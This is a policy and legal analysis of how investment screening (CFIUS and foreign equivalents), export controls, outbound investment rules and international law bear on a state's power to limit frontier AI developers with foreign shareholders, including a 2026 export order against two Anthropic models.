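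The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If concerns remain, an investigation of up to 45 more days follows, which CFIUS can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS staff weigh the threat that the investor poses, the vulnerability of the business, and the consequences for national security if the investor exploited that vulnerability. CFIUS may then clear the deal, negotiate conditions, or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

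The parties can extend these time limits by withdrawing a notice and refiling it, which restarts the review. CSIS reports that roughly a quarter of the transactions in 2024 involved a refiling and that some lawyers tell clients to allow five or six months. About 90 per cent of reviewed deals cleared over the past five years.

The president may suspend or prohibit a transaction, or order the buyer to divest. He must first find that there is credible evidence the foreign investor might impair national security, and that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, are inadequate to deal with the risk. Courts cannot review those findings. But when Ralls, a Chinese-owned wind farm company, sued CFIUS, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government must show the investor its unclassified evidence and let it respond.

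### One fund, three stakes

A fund wholly owned by a Gulf government could buy 3 per cent of a large American developer in non-voting shares, with no access to technical information, no board role and no say in decisions. The purchase would not give the fund control, nor would it be a covered investment, which requires at least one of those three rights. CFIUS would therefore have no jurisdiction unless a side agreement gave the fund something more.

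A foreign investor may hold up to 10 per cent of a company's voting interest, whatever the price, without a review for control if the purchase is solely for passive investment, according to the rules reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301 Transactions that are covered control transactions*. An open-market purchase of 7 per cent is one example.

The 10 per cent limit allows some very large purchases after a stock market listing. A sovereign wealth fund that bought all of Amazon's shares in Anthropic, worth more than $200 billion in November 2026, would have only about 9 per cent of the general vote. If CFIUS counted votes the same way, the fund would not need to file as long as it stayed passive.

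The passive label also depends on conduct. Under the definition FindLaw reproduces, an investor must not intend to exercise control, have any purpose other than passive investment, or act inconsistently with that purpose. A fund that bought shares and then campaigned against a treaty could lose the label. CFIUS would still have to show that the fund had control, or that the investment gave it access or a role in decisions, and a minister's phone call to a chief executive isn't a covered transaction.

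If the developer is a TID US business and the same fund also gets a board observer, who attends meetings but does not vote, the fund's 3 per cent stake becomes a covered investment. CFIUS can then review it, impose conditions on it or refer it to the president. The regulations include a nearly identical example with a 4 per cent stake. An advisory seat like ASML's on Mistral's strategic committee might well have the same effect in an American company, because another example treats a right to be consulted on licensing a critical technology as enough.

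The fund must file only if it meets one of two tests in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*. The first, which covers government money, applies when the investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business and a single foreign state has a substantial interest in the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the thresholds at 25 per cent of the votes in the American company and 49 per cent of the votes in the investor. The fund, with 3 per cent and an observer, does not meet this test. The second test is whether the developer would need an export licence to send one of its critical technologies to the investor's country. That depends on how American law classifies the developer's models.

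With 26 per cent of the votes and its observer, the fund meets the government test. It must file at least 30 days before closing or risk a penalty of $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In a company with scattered shareholders, that share of the votes might also amount to control, but at Anthropic it normally would not. Anthropic's ordinary voting shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so the fund would need 52 per cent of those shares to reach 26 per cent, which would cost more than $500 billion. The 25 per cent threshold will seldom matter at a developer whose founders hold most of the votes.

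The filing duty also has a gap, because it applies only to a "covered transaction". A fund with 26 per cent of the votes but no board observer, no access to the developer's information and no realistic prospect of control might argue that it owes no filing. CFIUS could answer that a founder's controlling share may lapse, leaving the fund with much more power. A government that wants assurance about a developer's owners should not rely on CFIUS winning that argument.

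### Who counts as the investor when the money comes through a fund

Large state investors often put money into funds that someone else manages, usually a general partner, while limited partners supply most of the capital. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner may even sit on the fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment. The fund must have an exclusive manager who is not a foreign person, and the limited partner must have no control over investment decisions, no power to dismiss the manager on its own, and no access to the target company's technical secrets. A Gulf government that met these conditions could supply 90 per cent of the fund's money and stay outside the rules.

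If a general partner runs the investor, the ownership test for mandatory filing also looks at the foreign government's share of the general partner, not its share of the money. For a fund such as MGX's, the result would depend on who owns the managing entity. The test combines stakes only when they belong to governments within the same foreign state, so it would count Abu Dhabi's stake together with Dubai's but not with Qatar's.

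The exception ends when a foreign investor receives technical information. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign limited partner in an exempt fund receives a target company's technical secrets. The limited partner's indirect investment then requires a filing, even though the fund's own investment does not.

The system therefore screens for influence and access much more than for whose money it is. This explains how Chinese investors could own part of SpaceX without any known violation. Those who held only an economic interest, through an American manager, may have had nothing to report to CFIUS. Senators Warren and Kim raised the matter with the Pentagon in *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX*, noting that the company carried out an estimated 83 per cent of all spacecraft launches in 2024.

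### Is a frontier model a "critical technology"?

A technology can be strategically vital without meeting the legal definition of a "critical technology", which is limited to items on existing lists. These cover military items, many of the civilian goods and technologies with military uses that need an export licence, certain nuclear items, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and emerging or foundational technologies that the Commerce Department controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An AI model qualifies only when an export control places it in one of these categories.

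The United States came close to a general control in January 2025, when the Biden administration restricted exports of model weights. According to King & Spalding, the rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations. The Trump administration then decided not to enforce it. The CFIUS filing test depends on whether a licence "would be required", so it is unclear whether a requirement that nobody has been enforcing counts.

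In June 2026 the Commerce Department put a temporary export control on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department relied partly on section 1758, codified as section 4817 of the US Code. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power. The order lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

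The models were arguably critical technologies for those eighteen days. The order required a licence for every foreign person worldwide, so a foreign fund that signed a binding agreement on 15 June for a small stake and a board observer would probably have had to file. It would not have had to file if it had signed a week earlier, because the parties generally assess the technology as of the date they sign. A court might have disagreed that the models were critical technologies, since Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat a model itself as a controlled technology, and the order was a letter to one company, not based on any published rule.

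The classification has a limited effect because a company is also a TID US business if it holds enough sensitive personal data. A developer whose chatbot retains health or financial details about more than a million Americans probably qualifies. The observer's stake would then be a covered investment, and the 26 per cent stake would require a filing, even if the model were not on any export control list. An export control would make filing mandatory rather than voluntary for small investors with access, but the fund with 3 per cent and no access would remain outside the committee's jurisdiction however dangerous the model was.

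### Four cases, and who decided them

CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so the public record consists mostly of press reports and company statements. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, a Saudi Aramco fund, to sell its shares in Rain AI after a CFIUS review. Rain was a small California start-up designing AI chips, with Sam Altman as an early investor, and Prosperity7 had led its $25 million funding round in 2022. The case shows that the government will undo even a small deal that has already closed if the technology worries it. In 2024, Prosperity7 invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu. There is no evidence that the forced sale led to this investment, but US screening does not stop an excluded investor from backing a developer elsewhere.

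The review of the chipmaker Cerebras took longer but ended more favourably. G42, one of MGX's founding partners, was Cerebras's main customer and had agreed to buy $335 million of its stock. The companies notified CFIUS, then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. The review continued anyway and delayed Cerebras's planned stock market listing. On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that the committee had cleared G42's minority stake. Non-voting shares may therefore put a deal outside the rules on paper, but it may still be prudent for a company that needs certainty to wait for clearance, especially when the shareholder also supplies most of its revenue.

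Anthropic, not the US government, excluded Saudi buyers from the 2024 sale of FTX's shares in the company. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money, citing national security. No report describes a CFIUS order. The shares carried no votes, so a purely financial Saudi purchase would probably have resembled the first version of the imaginary fund's stake, over which CFIUS has no jurisdiction. The distinction matters to another government assessing an American promise, because a company can abandon its own policy on investors at any board meeting.

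The TikTok case shows how long a forced sale can take when the company and its owner resist. The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app with many American users, in 2017 without notifying CFIUS, and later merged it into TikTok. CFIUS opened a review in 2019. President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest on 14 August 2020, and ByteDance went to court. The two sides spent much of 2021 and 2022 negotiating conditions under which ByteDance could keep the app, but the government decided they were inadequate.

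Congress eventually had to pass a separate statute, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024, which required ByteDance to sell TikTok or have the app lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court upheld the statute on 17 January 2025, but Trump postponed enforcement several times. On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the app would again count as Chinese-controlled under the statute.

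Almost five and a half years passed between the president's order and the restructuring, even though both parties in Congress wanted the result. The new owners include an Emirati state-backed fund, a foreign shareholder the government was willing to accept in place of one it distrusted. A divestment order is a slow remedy in a contested case. If a treaty required a developer to stop a training run within weeks, removing a troublesome shareholder would take too long.

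### The fast track for frequent investors

While Congress and the courts dealt with TikTok, the Trump administration was making it easier for favoured investors to buy. The America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for a "fast-track" process for investment from allied and partner countries, including investment in advanced technology (*Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program that May and began testing it with a small group of frequent investors, whose names it keeps confidential.

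An investor in the programme gives CFIUS information about its ownership, management and record before it has a particular deal in mind, so CFIUS can spend less time reviewing it later. Under the February 2026 draft, as CSIS describes it, an applicant would need about three cleared transactions in the previous three years and plans for another within twelve months. It would also need a clean record with the committee and few ties to adversary countries, which could hold no more than 10 per cent of the applicant and have no right to appoint its directors.

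These criteria suit some investors in frontier developers. Japan and the United Arab Emirates were among the five countries with the most CFIUS filings in 2024. A sovereign wealth fund with staff, lawyers and several earlier approvals could meet the criteria more easily than a small foreign technology company.

Lawyers and investors have doubted that the programme would save much time. Sidley's *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast-Track CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes an application that could be burdensome and benefits that are unclear. CSIS points out that an investor's good record covers only one part of the risk assessment, because officials must still examine each target company. Some commenters wanted lower fees or a presumption that a known investor's next deal is less risky. Others wanted stricter checks, such as mapping an applicant's business networks and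 verifying its answers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) cited Canyon Bridge, an American-registered private equity firm backed by Chinese state money. Trump blocked its bid for the chipmaker Lattice in 2017.

The programme had still not opened by September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, said it would launch in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). CFIUS says the programme will not change which transactions it can review or the legal process for reviewing them. The programme therefore creates no exemption for Gulf funds. At most, it could bring more of their money to American developers sooner, and any resulting effect on an American commitment would be political, not legal.

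### Screening in Britain, Europe and China

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers British buyers as well as foreign ones, so a British developer can't avoid it by finding a domestic investor. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, or the deal is void. Ministers can also review smaller stakes that give material influence, and purchases of assets. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. CFIUS rules would not normally cover a licence on its own.

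In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block foreign investments. A 2019 regulation created a system for sharing information but did not oblige every country to screen. In December 2025 the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a replacement that requires all member states to screen investments in a common set of sensitive areas, including AI. It also covers investments by European companies controlled by owners outside the Union. ASML's stake in Mistral would still count as an ordinary European investment. France could reject a Gulf buyer for Mistral, but neither France nor Brussels could use the regulation to order Mistral to stop training.

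China has used its review powers against a foreign buyer of a company based abroad. Since January 2021, its planning agency and commerce ministry have run a formal security review of foreign investment that covers important information technology. In January 2026 the ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. In April the planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to unwind it. Beijing treated the company's Chinese origins as more important than its registered address. A government willing to do this has little to fear from a minority shareholder, and it also has other ways to direct its AI companies.

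### Limits on outbound investment

The United States also restricts what its own investors may fund abroad. These outbound rules come closer to limiting AI development than anything in CFIUS law, because they depend partly on what the foreign company builds. Regulations that took effect on 2 January 2025 bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems, including any trained with more than 10^25 computational operations. Investors must notify the government if the systems were trained with somewhat less computation.

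The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications, covering chips and AI, in about 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The first penalty, which Newsroom America reported on 7 October 2026, was a $200,000 fine for a company called Amidi. It had not notified the Treasury that a foreign entity it controlled had invested $92,478 in the Chinese AI firm Noematrix. The case shows that officials can find small, indirect stakes.

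Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules to implement it, with comments due by 7 December. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) named China, Russia and North Korea among the countries affected. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) reported that the proposal adds prohibitions on AI and biotechnology deals. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) called the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

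Under an outbound rule, the Chinese developer can still train its model with money from other investors. But the rule shows that a government can base an investment restriction on a training threshold and require investors to ask about computing power before they buy. Parties to a treaty could likewise forbid their funds from financing a developer in any country that exceeded the agreed limit. This would strengthen the home state's promise.

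### Could a mitigation agreement limit what a company builds?

CFIUS's one instrument for governing a company's internal conduct is the mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that the parties accept in return for clearance. Typical conditions keep foreign investors away from technical data, reserve certain posts for American citizens or require an outside monitor. Because the American company can be a party alongside the investor, CFIUS could in principle ask a developer to promise not to train beyond some threshold without government consent.

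Two precedents went far in this direction. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the national security agreement committed it to investing about $11 billion by 2028. The government also received a golden share, which gives it a veto over named decisions regardless of how many shares it holds. The president can block the company from moving its headquarters, shifting production or jobs abroad, or closing certain plants early, which gives the government control over what the company makes and where. The second precedent, a draft agreement with TikTok, would have let the government suspend the app in the United States if ByteDance broke its terms.

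A training limit would be harder to justify legally. CFIUS may impose conditions to reduce a national security risk created by the transaction. If a Qatari fund gains a board observer, a ban on sharing model weights with the observer serves that purpose. A cap on training serves it much less well, because the model would be just as dangerous if the fund had never invested. CFIUS would need to argue that foreign money made the training run possible, or that the investor was likely to push for it. The first argument might work for a very large investment but would seem contrived for a 1 per cent stake.

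The cap would also need the developer's consent. A developer that disliked it could drop the foreign investor and raise the money at home, as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all probably do for a single modest stake. The condition would also bind only the company in that deal. If OpenAI accepted a cap in exchange for a foreign investment and Google, which needs no such investor, did not, the United States would have restrained one developer and given its rivals an advantage. That is a poor way to carry out a promise that covers all of them. Such agreements also usually end when the foreign investor sells its shares.

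Officials would also have to verify compliance. The government rejected the TikTok terms partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor them. The app had some two billion lines of source code, which Oracle expected to need three years to review. Counting the chips in a training run may be easier than auditing a recommendation algorithm, but CFIUS is not an AI inspectorate. According to CSIS, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that monitoring existing agreements strained the committee's resources. The America First Investment Policy also favours conditions that a company can complete within a set time over permanent obligations, and a training cap would be permanent.

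The agreement would give other governments less assurance because it would be confidential. Federal law keeps the information that parties give CFIUS confidential, but allows some sharing with allies. A treaty partner such as China would not normally see the terms, let alone check that the developer was following them.

Mitigation is better suited to removing a particular investor's ability to interfere. CFIUS could require a foreign fund to let an American trustee vote its shares, stay out of decisions about training and release, and forgo technical information that would help it move the work abroad. If the fund broke those terms, the penalty could reach the full value of its stake. These conditions would be closely connected to the transaction, and the committee has long experience with similar ones. But it can impose them only on deals within its jurisdiction, which does not cover the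 passive stake with no access.

A foreign government could acquire frontier AI without buying into a developer. In the CFIUS examples that CustomsMobile reprints, a foreigner does not make a covered control transaction by licensing an American company's technology, or by buying proprietary software without the staff, customers or other assets that make up a business. Setting up a new company in the United States from scratch is also outside the rules. A sovereign wealth fund might therefore face a six-month review for 3 per cent of a developer and a board observer, while its government bought a copy of the developer's model with no CFIUS review. Only an export control could stop that sale, and the developer could still build its next model unless a domestic law on training prevented it.

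## Does foreign ownership reduce a state's legal power over a developer?

Foreign ownership barely reduces a government's legal power over a developer. That power depends on where the company operates and where it is incorporated, and selling shares abroad changes neither. No existing US statute clearly lets the government stop a training run, but that would be true even if Americans owned every share in OpenAI and Anthropic.

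### Why a company doesn't take its shareholders' nationality

Under international law, a state may regulate what happens on its territory, whoever does it. It may also regulate its own nationals, including companies formed under its law. Both grounds apply to Anthropic, a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic remains an American company if a fund in Doha buys some of its shares. Work that a developer does outside its home state raises harder questions because of where it takes place, whoever owns the developer.

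The leading case on foreign shareholders is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, decided in 1970. Barcelona Traction was a holding company, incorporated in Toronto in 1911, whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and a new Spanish company later acquired the business. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgians who, it said, owned most of the shares. The Court dismissed the case by fifteen votes to one because Belgium had no right to bring it. Only Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office, could bring a claim on the company's behalf, and Canada had stopped pursuing the matter years earlier.

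The judgment relies on the separation between a company and the people who own it. The Court held that a government that harms a company infringes only the company's rights, even though the shareholders lose money. Shareholders have some rights of their own, such as their vote and any dividend the company has declared. If a state attacks those rights directly, the shareholder's own government may complain. The judges also worried that, because shares in international companies are scattered and often change hands, competing claims from all the shareholders' governments could create "an atmosphere of confusion and insecurity in international economic relations".

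If the United States capped the size of training runs, the *Barcelona Traction* rule would prevent Singapore from bringing a claim on behalf of GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, even if the cap halved the value of GIC's Anthropic shares. Singapore might have a claim if the United States instead cancelled foreign funds' votes to stop them resisting the cap, because that would interfere with the shareholders' own rights. A general limit on training is therefore safer under international law than a measure aimed at foreign owners.

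In *Barcelona Traction* the company came from a third country. Under a restraint treaty, a home state would usually be acting against its own company, and no other government could bring a claim on the company's behalf. In 1970 the ICJ left open whether the shareholders' governments could then step in, and it returned to the question in *Diallo*. Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had founded two companies in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The government detained and expelled him after he tried to recover large debts from the state and from oil companies. In 2007 the ICJ held that Guinea could sue over Diallo's personal treatment and his direct rights as a shareholder, but not on behalf of the companies, because they were Congolese. In 2010 it found that the detention and expulsion had been unlawful but that Congo had not violated his rights as a shareholder.

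Diallo fully controlled both companies. If Guinea couldn't protect them, Japan would have little hope of protecting OpenAI on the basis of SoftBank's 13 per cent stake. The Court left open a narrow exception for investors whom a state had required to incorporate locally before doing business there, but that wouldn't cover a fund that buys shares in a company Americans founded.

States can agree on a different rule by treaty, as the *ELSI* case shows. The American firm Raytheon and one of its subsidiaries owned all of ELSI, an electronics manufacturer in Palermo. When they decided to close the business in 1968, the mayor requisitioned the factory, and ELSI filed for bankruptcy within weeks. The United States sued Italy under a 1948 commercial treaty that protected American investors' right to control and manage companies they owned in Italy.

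A chamber of the ICJ heard the claim even though ELSI was an Italian company, and rejected it in 1989 by four votes to one. ELSI had been close to insolvency, and the chamber wasn't persuaded that the requisition had prevented Raytheon from winding it up in an orderly way. Winning would have brought only compensation, since the requisition had ended two decades earlier. Investment treaties may similarly make a training limit more expensive, but the home state would still have the power to impose it.

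American courts also look to where a company was formed. In *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano* (1982), female secretaries sued the wholly owned New York subsidiary of a Japanese trading house for giving its executive jobs only to Japanese men. The company argued that a treaty with Japan let it choose its executives freely. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a company formed in New York was American under the treaty's definition and couldn't claim that right. SoftBank's minority stake in OpenAI would be a much weaker basis for such an argument.

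American courts generally can't hear lawsuits against foreign governments. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 extends this immunity to some companies that foreign states own, but not to companies formed in the United States, so Qatar could not make Anthropic immune even by buying all of it. A valid statute would also override any veto over training plans that an investor had negotiated with a developer, and the investor would have at most a claim for money.

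When the law takes a company's owners into account, it usually gives the government more power over the company. In the *Daimler* case of 1916, Britain's highest court accepted that a company formed in England could count as an enemy in wartime if Germans controlled it. CFIUS's power to attach conditions to a foreign investment is a milder example.

### Treaties that already make states answer for private companies

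States have accepted treaty duties over private companies for decades, and those duties depend little on who owns the companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has the most direct wording, requires each party to prohibit people and companies "anywhere on its territory", or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids the state itself to do. Each party must back the prohibition with criminal law and apply that law to its citizens when they act abroad, though this last duty covers only individuals, not companies.

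A chemical plant in Texas is subject to the American ban on chemical weapons whether its owner is Dow or the German company BASF. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to impose such a ban on everyone in its territory. An AI treaty could copy that clause almost word for word, with training runs above an agreed size as the prohibited activity. It would still depend on national legislatures to pass the necessary laws. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing statute until October 1998.

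The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further in one respect, because Article VI makes each state responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. On the usual reading, the state answers for the company's conduct as if it were its own, so it could be in breach even if it had supervised the company carefully. Article VI also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, a duty that most governments with a space industry meet through licensing.

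The Outer Space Treaty does not define "national activities" or explain how to identify the appropriate state, which leaves some room for ownership to matter. American law uses ownership to extend the government's reach, so a company incorporated abroad may need an American launch licence if Americans hold the controlling interest. Foreign shareholders do not exempt an American company from licensing, and SpaceX needs its licences despite its Gulf shareholders.

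The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the United States signed in September 2024, is much looser. Article 3 applies the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party must address the risks either by applying the convention's principles and obligations directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. A company's ownership does not affect this choice. The convention also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, so it would rarely cover the training of an unreleased model.

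An investor state does not become responsible for a developer's conduct just by owning shares in it. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct normally counts as a state's own only if the company acted on that state's instructions, acted under its direction or control, or exercised governmental authority. If Anthropic exceeded a training limit, Qatar would not be responsible unless it had directed the breach. Negotiators who wanted Qatar to be responsible for how developers used its money would have to write that duty into the treaty.

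### Why an American promise would probably need an Act of Congress

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty commitment can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in its courts. Texas police had arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, without telling him that he could contact his consulate, and a jury later convicted him of murder. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that the United States owed Medellín and 50 other Mexicans a review of their convictions. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with ICJ judgments, and President George W. Bush told state courts to obey the ruling.

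The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas. A treaty is enforceable in American courts without further legislation only if it is "self-executing", meaning its terms show that it should take effect directly as domestic law. Otherwise Congress has to pass a statute, and the president can't make the treaty enforceable on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its international obligations.

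A treaty limiting AI training would almost certainly need a statute, partly because a treaty does not create federal crimes by itself. Without one, the president could join the treaty with the Senate's consent and still be unable to stop OpenAI from training a model. Congress could also pass a statute in advance that lets a regulator limit training, and the president could then carry out the treaty through that regulator.

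The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block certain transactions when a threat from abroad creates a national emergency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the act covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The president might therefore have an argument against a company with foreign shareholders that he wouldn't have against a wholly American one. The argument would be weak, because shareholders don't own the company's computers or models, and because the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers.

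The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate scarce materials and services and make companies put defence orders first. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials raised the possibility of using it against the company. Congress passed the act in 1950 to increase defence production. A president might try to use it to stop a training run by allocating the computing power to someone else, but a court could well object.

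Export controls deal more directly with the technology, but they govern where it goes. In November 2026, the Commerce Department extended its controls on advanced chips to cover remote use through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This helps keep restricted users away from American chips, but it doesn't limit what an American developer trains on its own chips in Texas.

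### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export law to its hardest test by sending a letter that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the same model as the public Fable 5, but with some safeguards removed and for a smaller group of users. Officials had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

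David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models also had. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, notes that officials presented their evidence verbally and that the public accounts conflict, so it is hard to say who was right.

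The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

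Commerce eased the order after two weeks, letting more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (27 June 2026). It lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The two sides settled the matter through private letters and, as the Center for Data Innovation complains, published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government.

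Sovereign funds from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates owned shares in Anthropic throughout, but no account describes a foreign shareholder delaying or contesting the order. The trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. If so, the only investor known to have played a part was an American company, and it helped the government restrict the model.

The order's definition of a foreigner didn't depend on ownership either. According to Harvard Law Review, the relevant regulation covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there. A software company formed in Paris therefore lost access as a foreigner, while Anthropic counted as American whatever share of it foreign governments owned.

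### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The department can send one without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

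In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce relied on two provisions. One is a regulation on exports for use by military intelligence agencies in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review points out that the military intelligence rule fits the order badly. The order applied to a teacher in Canada as much as to a Russian officer, and Commerce did not explain which military intelligence use it feared.

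Using a model over the internet may not even be an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users received only answers to their questions, not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law went that far.

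One possible answer for the government was that access can give away some of the underlying technology, because foreign developers can train their own models on large numbers of a better model's replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't count handing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A second possible answer was that some of Fable's replies might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon. But Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such replies.

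Rozenshtein is less critical and calls the legal framework at least plausible. His opinion is somewhat more credible because he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon and had no obvious reason to favour the government here. Both analyses nevertheless conclude that weights are the easiest thing to control under export law and that ordinary use of a chatbot is hard to classify as an export. The order affected millions of users who had no access to the weights, so Commerce's legal case was weakest for the part of the order that had the most effect.

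A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable was informational material. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to rule on it. Anthropic had obeyed at once, without knowing whether the order was valid. Over a few weeks, a government may get considerable compliance even when its legal authority is doubtful, because companies that need licences and goodwill will hesitate to defy it. Companies would have much more reason to go to court over a treaty that lasted for years.

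### What the order shows about limits on training

The order restricted who could use two finished models. It did not limit training, and Commerce could not have used the same letter to stop a training run. If American employees train a model in an American data centre, nothing crosses a border and no foreigner receives anything. Under the order, Anthropic could have spent those 18 days training a successor, provided it kept its foreign staff away from the restricted models. It could also have continued to serve Americans if it had been able to identify them.

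Export controls could slow training indirectly. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights would deny access to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Losing these employees would hurt most developers. But this would be a crude way to carry out a treaty that limited computing power, because it would restrict people by nationality, and a developer with an all-American staff could continue training at full speed.

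The order is better evidence about limits on releasing models than about limits on training them. One letter took two models off the world market in an evening, and people in every country could see that they were gone. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials were trying to address a safety problem and probably focused on foreigners because the only legal tool at hand required it. If a treaty limited the release of dangerous models, the United States could probably comply quickly for a while. The other parties would find it much harder to confirm that a training run had stopped.

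Even a clear statute would have to survive constitutional challenges. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unsettled whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case they do. A cap on the computing power used in training looks easier to defend than a rule about who may publish weights, because it restricts a physical activity before there is anything to publish. An American company could raise the same constitutional objections whether its owners were domestic or foreign.

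### The Pentagon's designation and the courts

Judges have limited the government in one dispute with Anthropic, although they disagreed about how far. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which would have ended Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March under two laws. It also began removing Anthropic's Claude models and stopped contractors from using them in military work. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

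On 27 August a federal court in northern California set aside one designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

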